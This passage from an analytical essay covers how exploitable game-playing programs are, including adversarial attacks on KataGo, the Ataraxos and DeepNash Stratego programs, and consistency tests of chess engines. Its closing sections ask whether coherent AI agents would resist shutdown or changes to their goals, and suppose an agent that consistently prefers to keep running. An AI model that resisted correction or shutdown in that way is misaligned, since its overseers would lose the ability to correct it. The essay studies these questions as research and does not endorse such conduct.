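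DeepNash only approximates this procedure. It uses a network to estimate the probabilities instead of computing them exactly, and the reference changes after a fixed number of learning steps, whether or not play has settled. The network also gives every legal move some probability, including terrible ones, so the developers added a training stage that removes very unlikely moves, and they applied further filters during play. The convergence proof therefore explains why the method might work but doesn't bound the finished program's exploitability.

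In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong players on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, placing third in its all-time ranking. It also won more than 97% of its games against eight existing Stratego programs. Google DeepMind (2022) presented the ranking as evidence that DeepNash is very hard to exploit. But an adversary learned to beat KataGo when KataGo already had an even better record against people. Perolat and colleagues say that estimating a best response during training is computationally intractable in Stratego, and the main results they report for DeepNash come from matches.

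### A stronger Stratego program

By August 2025, Ataraxos had become the first program to reach superhuman strength at Stratego. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained it for a few thousand dollars, also by regularized self-play. Ataraxos starts training with large learning steps and a strong penalty, then both shrink in proportion. This reduces the cycling without making learning too slow at the start or distorting the final strategy.

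Ataraxos also searches during play, which DeepNash does not. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move under several of these predictions. It then adjusts its move probabilities as it would in training.

Ataraxos's match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, was closer to a test of exploitability than most matches are. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had time to prepare between games. They played 20 games over three weeks, and he earned a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one.

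The match is good evidence that Ataraxos has no weakness that an expert can find and use within 20 games, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand an adversary trained to beat it. The passing attack on KataGo was one of the simplest in Go and among those that took the least compute to train, yet its adversary played about 92,000 games while learning it. Sokota and colleagues also report that Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship, but those opponents had less chance to study it.

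### Exact exploitability in medium-sized games

Stratego is too large to compute exact exploitability, and Leduc poker may be too small to be informative. A program can learn Leduc by repeatedly visiting its 936 information sets, whereas in a large game it must handle situations it has never seen. Rudolph and colleagues report that the original PSRO paper computed exact exploitability only in Leduc, and that the DeepNash paper did not compute it.

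Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote software that calculates exact best responses in five games with 6 million to 27 million information sets. One is a version of Liar's Dice. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex, a connection game, in which players cannot see their opponent's pieces. Tic-tac-toe and Hex each have two sets of rules. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to move onto an occupied space loses the turn.

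They compared seven learning methods. Four came from game theory: PSRO, R-NaD, a neural version of fictitious play, and ESCHER, a neural version of CFR. The other three were policy-gradient methods, which play against their current selves and make successful actions more likely. One of these, magnetic mirror descent, chooses its next strategy π to maximize

average value of π − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current strategy)

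Here KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, ρ is a reference strategy, α is the strength of the penalty, and η controls the size of each step. The first KL term keeps the strategy from becoming too predictable, and the second keeps it from changing too fast. PPO, the most common policy-gradient method, has similar features, although it is a general-purpose method that was not designed for games with hidden information.

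Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings for each method in each game, then retested the best five with new random seeds, for a total of 7,000 training runs. The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. R-NaD and fictitious play sometimes matched them but usually did worse. ESCHER did badly everywhere, and PSRO did badly in most of the games.

The table gives some of their figures for two games. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and exploitability is half of NashConv, so an exploitability of 1 means that a best response wins every game from either seat.

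| Method | Hidden tic-tac-toe | Abrupt hidden Hex |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO, median of 50 settings | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PSRO, level reached by the best tenth of settings | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Magnetic mirror descent (approximate) | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Fictitious play with exact best responses, 512 rounds | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Discounted CFR with a complete table, 512 rounds | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

PSRO's scores resemble the rock-paper-scissors example, where exploitability stayed at its maximum until the population was complete. The study trained all the neural methods for only 10 million steps, and preliminary tests suggested they would have kept improving. It also used the original version of PSRO, not the dozens of later variants, and four of its five games are very similar.

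Even so, the results suggest that self-play with a single current opponent is not necessarily worse than training with a population. Self-play's poor reputation may come partly from bad settings. The policy-gradient methods did best when the bonus for keeping play random was between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. With too small a bonus, a program can become predictable and start to cycle.

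Regularized self-play still left the networks much more exploitable than discounted CFR, the table-based method. A score of 0.14 means that a best response would win about 57% of games if none were drawn, and discounted CFR's score is hundreds of times lower. Like Cepheus, discounted CFR covers the entire game, while the networks had to generalize from the games they played.

### Solly and Generals.io

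*Beyond Reasoning* also tests R-NaD, using a Liar's Poker program called Solly. Solly became harder to exploit as it trained for the three-player game, but the two-player results are easier to interpret because an equilibrium strategy guarantees safety from exploitation when there are only two players.

Each player in that game holds only three digits, each between 1 and 3. Solly won 60% of 1,000 hands against the language model GPT-4.1 and 48% of 100 hands against experts who had played for high stakes on Wall Street, though 100 hands are too few to distinguish that result from a tie. A small network trained for a million steps to exploit Solly won 56% of 1,000 hands against it, or 0.12 units per hand. In the three-player game, an exploiter with layers four times as wide did no better. Regularized self-play had therefore produced a program that played about evenly with experts but could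 still be exploited by an attack that took little compute, even in a very small game.

Self-play without a population has also produced a superhuman program for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained the program for seven days on four GPUs with a plain policy-gradient method. It came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These results show that a population isn't necessary for superhuman strength in a complicated game with hidden information. They don't measure exploitability, though someone who plays 256 games against the same program has more chances to find its weaknesses than most opponents do.

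### Exploiting weak opponents

A program that keeps its exploitability low by playing an equilibrium strategy gives up some of what it could win from a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays paper with probability λ, and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy, wins an average of 0.25λ per game from the player who chooses rock half the time, but could lose four times as much, λ per game, to an opponent who always plays scissors.

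In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) try to avoid this drawback with a poker program that adapts to its opponent by reading a record of their previous hands together. It trains against a league of older versions of itself and hand-written players with typical faults, such as folding too often or betting on almost everything. In Leduc poker, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the flawed players it had trained against and 1.16 from flawed players it had not met. With the record hidden, it won only 0.54 and 0.52, so about half of the profit came from adapting.

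Murgoci and colleagues also report that AlphaExploitem nearly breaks even against an equilibrium strategy, and conclude that the program plays robustly. This test cannot show that a program is hard to exploit, because an equilibrium strategy doesn't adapt to exploit its opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy, including always playing rock. A convincing test would be to train an adversary against AlphaExploitem.

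Such an adversary could also exploit a program's ability to adapt, by playing too cautiously until the program adjusts and then switching to a style that beats the adjusted play. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not properly evaluate opponents who change their play. One of their test players for a simpler poker game does alternate between wild betting and constant folding, but it switches every 50 hands regardless of what AlphaExploitem has learned.

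### Whether these methods would help in Go

None of these studies applies a league, PSRO or regularized learning to Go at KataGo's strength. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that methods designed to minimize exploitability typically do not scale to games with very many possible actions.

Regularization mainly addresses a problem that Go doesn't have. In Stratego and poker, a player has to randomize to avoid being predictable, and a penalty for predictable play keeps self-play from swinging between definite choices. Go has an unbeatable strategy that requires no randomness, and KataGo loses because its network misjudges certain positions. The penalty might make training games more varied, but large rings of stones would probably remain rare.

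A league seems better suited, because its exploiters would steer games towards whatever the main agent misjudges. The nine-round experiment already included the central part of a league, an adversary that trains against the latest program, and each new adversary took far more compute than the defence against it. A population like Czempin and Gleave's would take even more compute. Training 80 opponents for as long as KataGo's 2022 network was trained would take about 1.7 million days on a single V100 GPU.

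Martin and Sandholm propose a way to produce exploiters with less computation. They train a second network that takes a player's whole strategy as input and outputs an approximate best response to it. When the strategy changes, this network can reuse what it learned about similar strategies, which avoids training a new exploiter from scratch. If the strategy is itself a neural network, the input is that network's parameters. It is unclear whether the method could work for a Go network, because they tested it on games with continuous choices and a Go network has many millions of parameters.

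## Human players against superhuman programs

The trained adversaries in Go played tens of thousands of games or more to learn an attack, while a person can learn one from a few game records and then adapt it to a different program. People may also notice weaknesses that no researcher was looking for, especially when anyone can play the program.

### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's game records, then played without computer help. Wang and colleagues report that he won more than 90% of his games on the public Go server KGS against a top-ranked KataGo bot unaffiliated with the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

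In one game Pelrine gave the bot a nine-stone handicap, which meant the bot took Black and started with nine stones already on the board. With that advantage, a human professional would beat any opponent, human or computer, practically every time. Pelrine still won, which nobody could do against a superhuman program by playing ordinary good Go.

Pelrine learned the attack from an adversary that had been trained by computer, so his games show that a person can learn the attack and carry it out, but not that a person would have discovered it. But he had much less information than the adversary did. The adversary's search runs KataGo's network before every move, while Pelrine could see only the board.

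Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. Human players adapted better to new opponents than the trained adversary, which had won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could therefore learn an attack on a program that is freely available and use it against one that is not.

### Wins against a hardened network

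In 2024 Pelrine tried three newer attacks on KataGo's December 2023 network, which had already trained on ring positions for a year. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the research project's website, shows the games and how he reached each win.

| Attack | Date of win | KataGo's visits per move | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 10 March 2024 | 1 | Some failed first; several more failed at 256 and 512 visits |
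| Continuous cyclic | 19 May 2024 | 512 | More than 20 |
| Big cyclic | 4 July 2024 | 4,096 | Won after two failures |

This network becomes superhuman at about 64 visits, so only the two cyclic wins came against a superhuman opponent.

In the gift game, Pelrine prepared three places where KataGo might give away two stones. KataGo did so at two of them, and each gift revived a group of Pelrine's that should have been dead. He also had to keep the score fairly close, because in some earlier attempts he received a gift and still lost on points. When KataGo searched more, Pelrine could prepare the positions just as well, but KataGo no longer gave away the stones.

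The continuous attack was the hardest to carry out. In many failed attempts, Pelrine got KataGo to build the ring and surrounded it, but KataGo defended the ring in time. He finally succeeded by using a distraction, a threat to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring. The threatening move also filled one of the ring's liberties. Connecting the tail would have lost the whole ring, so KataGo played elsewhere and let the tail go. On its next move, it could still have saved the ring and kept a considerable lead by capturing some of the stones inside, but it played elsewhere again and lost the ring. The researchers suspect that the last threat has to look like an ordinary profitable move unrelated to the ring.

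For the big attack, Pelrine aimed for a large ring with an eye, surrounded by groups with many liberties. The extra liberties mean KataGo must calculate more before it can detect the capture. The researchers conclude from his quick success that people find this attack much easier to learn. But he tried it last, so his months of practice against the same network may also explain his speed.

Each of these results is a single win after some number of failures, so they don't give a win rate. Pelrine also played only the December network, not the one from May 2024, in order to compare the attacks with one another.

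### Weaknesses that the public found

Once the cyclic attack was public, online Go players began to look for variations. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that they found ring configurations that KataGo's hand-written training positions did not cover, and that the developers added these to the training. The players had generalized from one kind of ring to others, which the network had failed to do.

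Before the original research, Michael Dennis, another member of Wang's team, had constructed a board position that caused KataGo trouble, and this inspired the team to train adversaries. But constructing such a position is easier than finding a way to reach one against an opponent who is trying to win.

OpenAI held a much larger public test in April 2019 with OpenAI Five, its program for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. The program had learned by self-play, playing about a fifth of its games against older versions of itself, and had just beaten the reigning world champions 2–0. For four days, anyone could sign up to play against it. OpenAI counted 7,257 competitive games, and the program lost 42 of them to 29 different teams.

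Players who beat OpenAI Five said they avoided the big group fights in which it excelled. They spread out and attacked undefended parts of the map, often with heroes who can turn invisible. Good human teams use these tactics against each other too, so some of its 42 losses may have been ordinary defeats by strong opponents.

Players found a clearer exploit in 2017, in an earlier OpenAI program that played Dota 2 one against one. Each side has a stream of computer-controlled soldiers that normally march towards the enemy and fight, but players could get the program's soldiers to chase them around the map instead. With dozens of soldiers out of the way, the program's tower eventually fell. Copies of the program had presumably never tried this against each other, and the trick required much less skill than winning a normal game against it.

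### Estimating what nobody has found

OpenAI Five lost about 0.6% of its public games, but this average over all opponents doesn't measure exploitability, which depends on the best opponent. A team with a reliable strategy may win most of its games and barely affect the average, because thousands of other teams are losing. Some teams evidently beat OpenAI Five more than once, since 29 teams shared 42 wins.

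When people win in this way, they show that a weakness can be used in real games. If others then repeat it, it can also be learned. But we can't infer from these wins how many weaknesses remain. We could estimate that number by having many people search independently. If they kept finding the same few weaknesses, there would probably not be many others. The players who beat KataGo did not search independently, though. Most of them began with the published ring games, so they were likely to find more rings.

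A lack of reported exploits is even weaker evidence. Professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo for about three years before anyone published the passing or cyclic attack. They were mostly trying to learn from the program or play well against it, so they had little reason to build a small dead group and wait a hundred moves for KataGo to surround it.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, apparently without using a weakness of this kind. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the three games, explains that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. The handicap and a time advantage were meant to make the chances roughly equal.

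Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while he was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated news brief, lists the hardware as four RTX 3090 graphics cards with 96 GB of memory in total. If that is right, 20 seconds probably allowed KataGo tens of thousands of visits, far more than it needs to be superhuman.

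| Game | Date | Winner | Margin | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo | Resignation | 245 moves |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | Nearly 300 moves |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 moves |

Shin Jin-seo lost the first game to KataGo. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) describes a crushing defeat in which KataGo surprised him with an early move. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) presented the loss as another failure by the best human player to get past AI.

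For the second game, Shin chose a version of the flying dagger, the long corner pattern that had once been a weakness of Go programs. He wanted to leave fewer decisions in which the stronger player could gain points, rather than hoping KataGo would misplay the pattern. Both sides know the sequence, and it settles a good part of the board, so a player who starts with a lead has a better chance of keeping it. The plan worked in the opening, but KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing.

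He played the third game in a similar way. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese account based on Yonhap news agency reports, describes a quiet contest over territory, in line with his stated plan to avoid fights. At move 80 he launched an attack that gave him a strong position from the top of the board to the centre. He turned this position into territory, then played cautiously and kept recounting the score until the end.

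Few people in the Go world expected Shin to win the match, and many would have counted a single victory as a success. KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at the same handicap. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, while noting the two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat the program at all, but Pelrine had done so years earlier while giving KataGo nine stones.

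### Why a handicap win is not an exploit

The detailed accounts of the second and third games describe no cyclic attack, and the conditions they list include no rule against one. DoNews mentions a successful attack on a large white group in the second game, but the scores make it very unlikely that this group was a ring of the kind the adversaries capture. Capturing a ring usually wins the game by about a hundred points or more. Shin won by 4.5 and 11.5 points after starting about 18.5 points ahead, so KataGo reduced his lead in both games.

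An exploit makes a program lose a game it should win. KataGo played White against two extra black stones, a position White should lose, so it could have played perfectly and still lost. By definition, a player in a lost position has an exploitability of zero. The loss is not a sign of non-transitivity either, since Shin is the strongest human player.

The margins do give a rough measure of the difference in strength. If both players' mistakes cost them points, then

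final margin = starting lead − points lost by Shin + points lost by KataGo

If the starting lead was 18.5 points, Shin lost 14 more points through mistakes than KataGo did in the second game and 7 more in the third. In the first game, the difference evidently used up the whole lead. These figures are approximate because the starting lead is an estimate, which 羊城晚报 puts at about 17 points, and because a player who is ahead may deliberately give up a few points to keep the position simple.

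The equation contains only the difference between the two players' mistakes, so we can't use it to work out how far either of them is from perfect play. In the second game, KataGo might have lost no points and Shin 14, or KataGo 20 and Shin 34. A perfect player might not have done better than KataGo against Shin, either. From a lost position, White has to choose moves that a particular opponent is likely to answer wrongly, and a game-theoretically perfect strategy doesn't identify those moves. KataGo's search isn't designed to find them either, since it tends to assume that Shin will answer as well as KataGo would.

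The match also did not test whether KataGo's newer networks still misjudge rings. Shin started with a lead that he only had to keep, and a cyclic attack would have risked losing it.

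## Whether these losses show incoherence

A lost game shows that a program made a mistake, but not that its evaluations contradict each other. Researchers can test for contradictions directly by giving the program two positions that must have the same value and comparing its evaluations. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, and a tester can know this without being able to outplay the program.

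### Contradictions in chess engines

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran four tests of this kind on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by self-play in the same way as AlphaZero. They gave it 400 visits per position, enough for superhuman play. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The tests rely on simple facts about chess:

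- Turning or reflecting the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.
- If White and Black exchange positions, and the turn to move passes with them, the player to move faces the same situation as before.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the result of correct play.
- Playing the best move should not change the evaluation much, so Leela's evaluation should stay about the same after the move it recommends.

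| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The positions in the first row were artificial, with four pieces on each side. Fluri and colleagues compared several versions of each one and recorded the largest difference, so this test had more chances to find a contradiction. The other positions came from master-level games.

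Large contradictions were rare. About 180 of the turned or reflected positions showed a difference of more than 0.5, which is the gap between an even game and one in which a player would score 75% on average. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that let White deliver checkmate. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%.

That collapse resembles KataGo's when it loses a ring of stones. But an engine that evaluates the position after a move is looking one move further ahead, and it doesn't necessarily contradict itself by changing its estimate after more calculation. The rotated boards are better evidence of incoherence, because Leela searches each version with the same 400 visits.

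More search makes Leela more consistent. In the recommended-move test, 11.2% of evaluations differed by more than 0.25 without search, 0.2% with 400 visits and 0.03% with 3,200. But random testing understates what an attacker could find. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the boards where Leela's evaluations differed most. With 1,600 visits, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.2–0.5% of the positions the algorithm tried, compared with 0.05% of random ones.

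### Where the contradictions come from

Stockfish, a top chess engine with a different kind of search, also failed all four tests. In 2025, *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, by Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, examined similar failures another team had reported. The original tests included many random positions and checkmate problems, and Stockfish searched only ten half-moves ahead. Martin and colleagues reproduced the results, and searching 15 or 20 half-moves deep did not remove the contradictions. On positions from real games, however, large contradictions almost disappeared at a depth of 20. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, every position had a depth beyond which the contradictions stopped.

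Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Turning the board changes that order, which changes the lines the search explores. They call this a feature of the search and not a bug, which is reasonable for developers who care about playing strength. But because move order can cause a failed test, a failure doesn't necessarily reveal anything about training.

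In Leela, some of the conflict lies inside the network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, gave the network chess puzzles with one clearly winning move and worked out which move it would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the policy head's final output did not, usually replacing an attacking move with a quiet one. In 97.0% of these cases, the network's value head estimated a better chance of winning after the winning move than after the one the policy head chose.

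This choice conflicts with the program's own estimate of the consequences. Sandmann and colleagues attribute it to a learned preference for safe play, and adjusting the network's internal activity against that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. They think these positions most likely never occurred in training. If the positions had occurred, Leela's search would have put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, and training would have pushed the policy head towards it. The full engine also finds the winning moves if it searches for long enough, so the conflict is between parts of the system, and search normally resolves such conflicts.

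For comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six general-purpose language models from late 2025 on 500 pawnless chess positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often called the rotated position illegal. They are not chess engines and did not use a chess search, so we can't tell how much of Leela's greater consistency comes from self-play. But the comparison suggests that strong chess programs have already lost most of the contradictions that a less specialized system would show.

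### Adding irrelevant stones in Go

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, tested Go programs by adding one or two stones that should not matter, usually inside territory one player already controlled. They used KataGo with 800 visits to check that the added stones barely changed the chance of winning. They then looked for positions where the tested program made a serious error it had not made without the added stones.

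Without search, KataGo's value head made at least one such error in every game tested, and its policy head did so in 92% of them. With 50 visits, the value head erred in 11 of 19 games and the policy head in 13. These rates are much higher than Leela's because they count every game in which an attacker could find at least one bad position among about 600,000 candidates. Fifty visits was also probably too few for superhuman play, since a later KataGo network needed about 64.

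The errors were often obvious to people. Three amateur players looked at a sample of 100 and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They recognized all the bad moves chosen without search as mistakes, and 70% of those chosen with search. Lan and colleagues found that the networks relied too heavily on which move had been played last, and adding stones changed which move that was. Averaging the policy head's output over two orders of the recent moves reduced the success rate of one-stone attacks on its choice of move from 84% to 58%.

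Lan and colleagues could not steer real games into these positions. The cyclic adversary could steer games into positions with rings, and breaking a ring can drastically change KataGo's evaluation of it while hardly affecting the true score. KataGo's evaluations are therefore incoherent in a way that an opponent can use to win, but this doesn't establish that anything is wrong with its preferences.

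### The argument that exploitation produces coherence

The distinction matters because of a well-known argument about preferences. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person pays a penny to swap a slice of mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. They end up with mushroom pizza again and a penny less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

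The person has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy was better in some respect and worse in none. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must behave as if it were maximizing expected utility. An expected utility maximizer scores how good each outcome is, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. If opponents or markets punish dominated strategies, and training removes whatever gets punished, then capable agents should become more coherent.

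Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He suggests that if a powerful machine still went in circles because avoiding them was too hard to compute, people would not be able to tell. KataGo is a partial counterexample. The attack on it went undiscovered for years, but an amateur can see the mistake that loses it a ring of stones.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first part of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examines the theorems that people cite and finds that none implies that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but this does not imply that violating the axioms leads to losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated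 strategies, but it assumes two of the axioms.

Thornley focuses on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent facing any two options to prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference, and still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this attitude a preferential gap. It differs from exact indifference because an exactly indifferent person would take the egg once the dollar was added.

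The owner of an egg and a dollar can avoid being exploited through this gap by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Without that policy, they might swap the egg and dollar for the album, and then swap the album for an egg alone. Following the policy doesn't require them to act against any preference, because they have no preference between the album and the egg. The pizza buyer could follow it only by refusing a swap that they prefer.

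Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments, not proofs. His defenders can also combine the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with a separate money-pump argument for each axiom. Thornley replies that those arguments depend on extra assumptions, and that the policy above defeats the arguments for completeness. The dispute is therefore partly about which policies training would produce, which mathematics alone can't settle.

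### Why the answer matters for correcting AI agents

The usual worry about coherent agents is that they would resist people's attempts to correct them by shutting them down or changing their goals, because an agent that ranks every outcome can often achieve more of what it ranks highly if it keeps running with its goals unchanged. An agent with a preferential gap between shutting down and continuing would have no preference that justified giving anything up to prevent the shutdown. Developers might want to rely on such a gap, but they could not if exploitation during training closed it.

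Self-play puts strong pressure on a program to become coherent, because the goal is unambiguous, every game gives a result to learn from, and the opponent improves as fast as the program does. KataGo had played tens of millions of such games when the first adversaries beat it. If training leaves exploitable incoherence even under these conditions, we should not assume that weaker pressure elsewhere will remove it. Several objections limit how far this conclusion extends.

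### False beliefs or inconsistent preferences

KataGo's losses may reflect false beliefs. Its goal is always to win, and it loses because it overestimates the safety of its stones. A traveller who crosses an unsafe bridge because the map is wrong can still have consistent preferences. Yudkowsky similarly points out that someone who knows more than you can choose bets that you are likely to lose. Thornley says that an agent may follow a dominated strategy because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability.

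The non-transitive match results are not evidence of inconsistent preferences either, because they involve three different players, each of whom prefers winning to losing. The superko rule also prevents a literal money pump on the board by forbidding a return to an earlier position.

Beliefs can be incoherent too. Suppose a bookmaker used Leela's evaluations to price tickets on two boards that differ only by a half turn. Each ticket would pay $1 if the player to move could force a win. If Leela's estimates made the ticket worth 30 cents for one board and 70 cents for the other, a customer could buy the first, sell the second, and make 40 cents whatever the truth was. The customer would need to know nothing about chess except that both boards have the same value. A customer could not guarantee a profit this way against a bookmaker whose beliefs were false but consistent.

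The adversary wins because KataGo overrates a particular ring, not because KataGo's evaluations are inconsistent. It would win just as often if KataGo also overrated the nearly identical position without a ring. The superko blind spot is a simpler case of false belief, because KataGo's evaluation stays the same when it should change.

The distinction itself is also hard to draw. Go and chess have no hidden information, so the true value of every position follows from the rules. An ideally coherent reasoner would work it out and play perfectly, and by that standard every mistake, even an amateur's, is a kind of incoherence. A more useful standard is whether a check that takes little computation would have exposed the conflict. Turning a chessboard takes very little, and in the cyclic attack, counting the ring's liberties would have been enough.

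By that standard, KataGo's judgements are incoherent, but its losses are not evidence that its preferences are inconsistent. Leela comes closer to having inconsistent preferences when its policy head ranks one move highest and its value head scores another move higher, but search usually removes that conflict before the engine plays.

### Flaws that training rarely punishes

Another objection is that self-play pushes a program to correct only the flaws that come up in training games and hurt one of the players. In a made-up example, a program trains on 50 million games and has two flaws, each of which takes 1,000 lost games to correct.

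| | Common flaw | Rare flaw |
|---|---|---|
| How often the position arises | 1 game in 100 | 1 game in 100,000 |
| How often the other copy punishes the mistake | 1 time in 2 | 1 time in 50 |
| Lost games to learn from | 250,000 | 10 |
| Games needed to correct the flaw | 200,000 | 5 billion |

In self-play, the opponent is a copy that misevaluates the position in the same way, so it rarely exploits the flaw. The flaw decides only one game in five million, so training against copies does almost nothing to correct it. An adversary that could reach the position in nine games out of ten and always exploit the mistake would win 90% of its games.

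The results for chess fit this explanation. Sandmann and colleagues found conflicts inside Leela's network in positions that were most likely absent from its training. Exploitability is also lowest where training covers the whole game, as in limit poker. Stockfish is also more consistent on realistic positions, but Martin and colleagues attribute this to its search, so it is weaker support.

A defender of the coherence argument can accept all this. Training removes the weaknesses it exposes, so longer or more varied training should remove more of them. But what KataGo learned from one kind of ring did not reliably transfer to the next, so how well the argument holds up depends on generalization as well as sampling. A few examples might be enough if a program learned a general rule from each exploit, but if it learned only the particular case, training would have to sample almost every variation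 an opponent could find.

### Frozen victims

The Go programs could not learn during the attack. A person who lost a huge ring would probably look out for rings in the next game, but KataGo makes the same mistake as often as the adversary can set it up. An agent that learned from each loss might be exploitable only briefly. The pizza buyer might notice the missing penny after one round of trades. Thornley's policy also depends on memory, since the agent has to know which options it has turned down.

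The nine-round experiment partly supports this objection. Defence took so much less compute than attack that a victim that kept learning could have forced the attacker to use a great deal more. But the victim needed many games, rather than one loss, to learn each defence, and the next adversary still beat it.

A better test would let the victim update after every game and count how many games it lost before each exploit stopped working. If the number fell from one exploit to the next, the victim would be learning something general. If it stayed the same, continual learning would only limit the damage from each attack. The test should also let the attacker learn, because it could try to teach the victim bad habits and then exploit them.

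The results for frozen victims still matter in practice, because any fixed version of a program is a frozen victim, and an exploit that works on one copy will work on the others. The results are weaker evidence of what an agent would become after years of learning from people trying to exploit it.

### One goal or many

A Go program ranks a win above a loss, and with no third outcome, its preferences can't form a cycle or a preferential gap. Self-play in Go therefore can't show whether training removes inconsistent preferences among money, safety and friendship, or between shutting down and continuing. It tests only how well a program chooses moves to reach a goal its developers have fixed.

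A single goal also makes a loss easy to recognize. Outside games, an apparent money pump may be exactly what the agent wanted. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an airline boasts of having money-pumped a traveller who paid to end up back at home, but the traveller isn't worried because he wanted to make the trip. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, namely one that rates that history above all others. We therefore have to make some assumption about what an agent cares about before we can call its behaviour incoherent, and in Go we can take that assumption from the rules.

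One reply is that if training can't remove conflicting judgements with a single goal, which should be the easier case, it seems unlikely to do better with many. But preferences may be much simpler than Go positions. Three pizza toppings allow only a few patterns of preference, and a trader could soon test them all, while Go has far more positions than any training run could cover. Training might then remove cyclic preferences quickly and still leave an enormous number of false beliefs. The results from Go are better evidence of how hard it is to correct judgements across a vast range of situations than of how hard it is to make preferences consistent.

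### Predictions for agents outside games

If the losses come purely from false beliefs, an agent could have stable, consistent goals and still lose money to people who know its blind spots. Giving it the correct facts should change its decision immediately. Its exploitability would not be evidence that it would accept correction, because an agent can misjudge many things and still consistently prefer to keep running.

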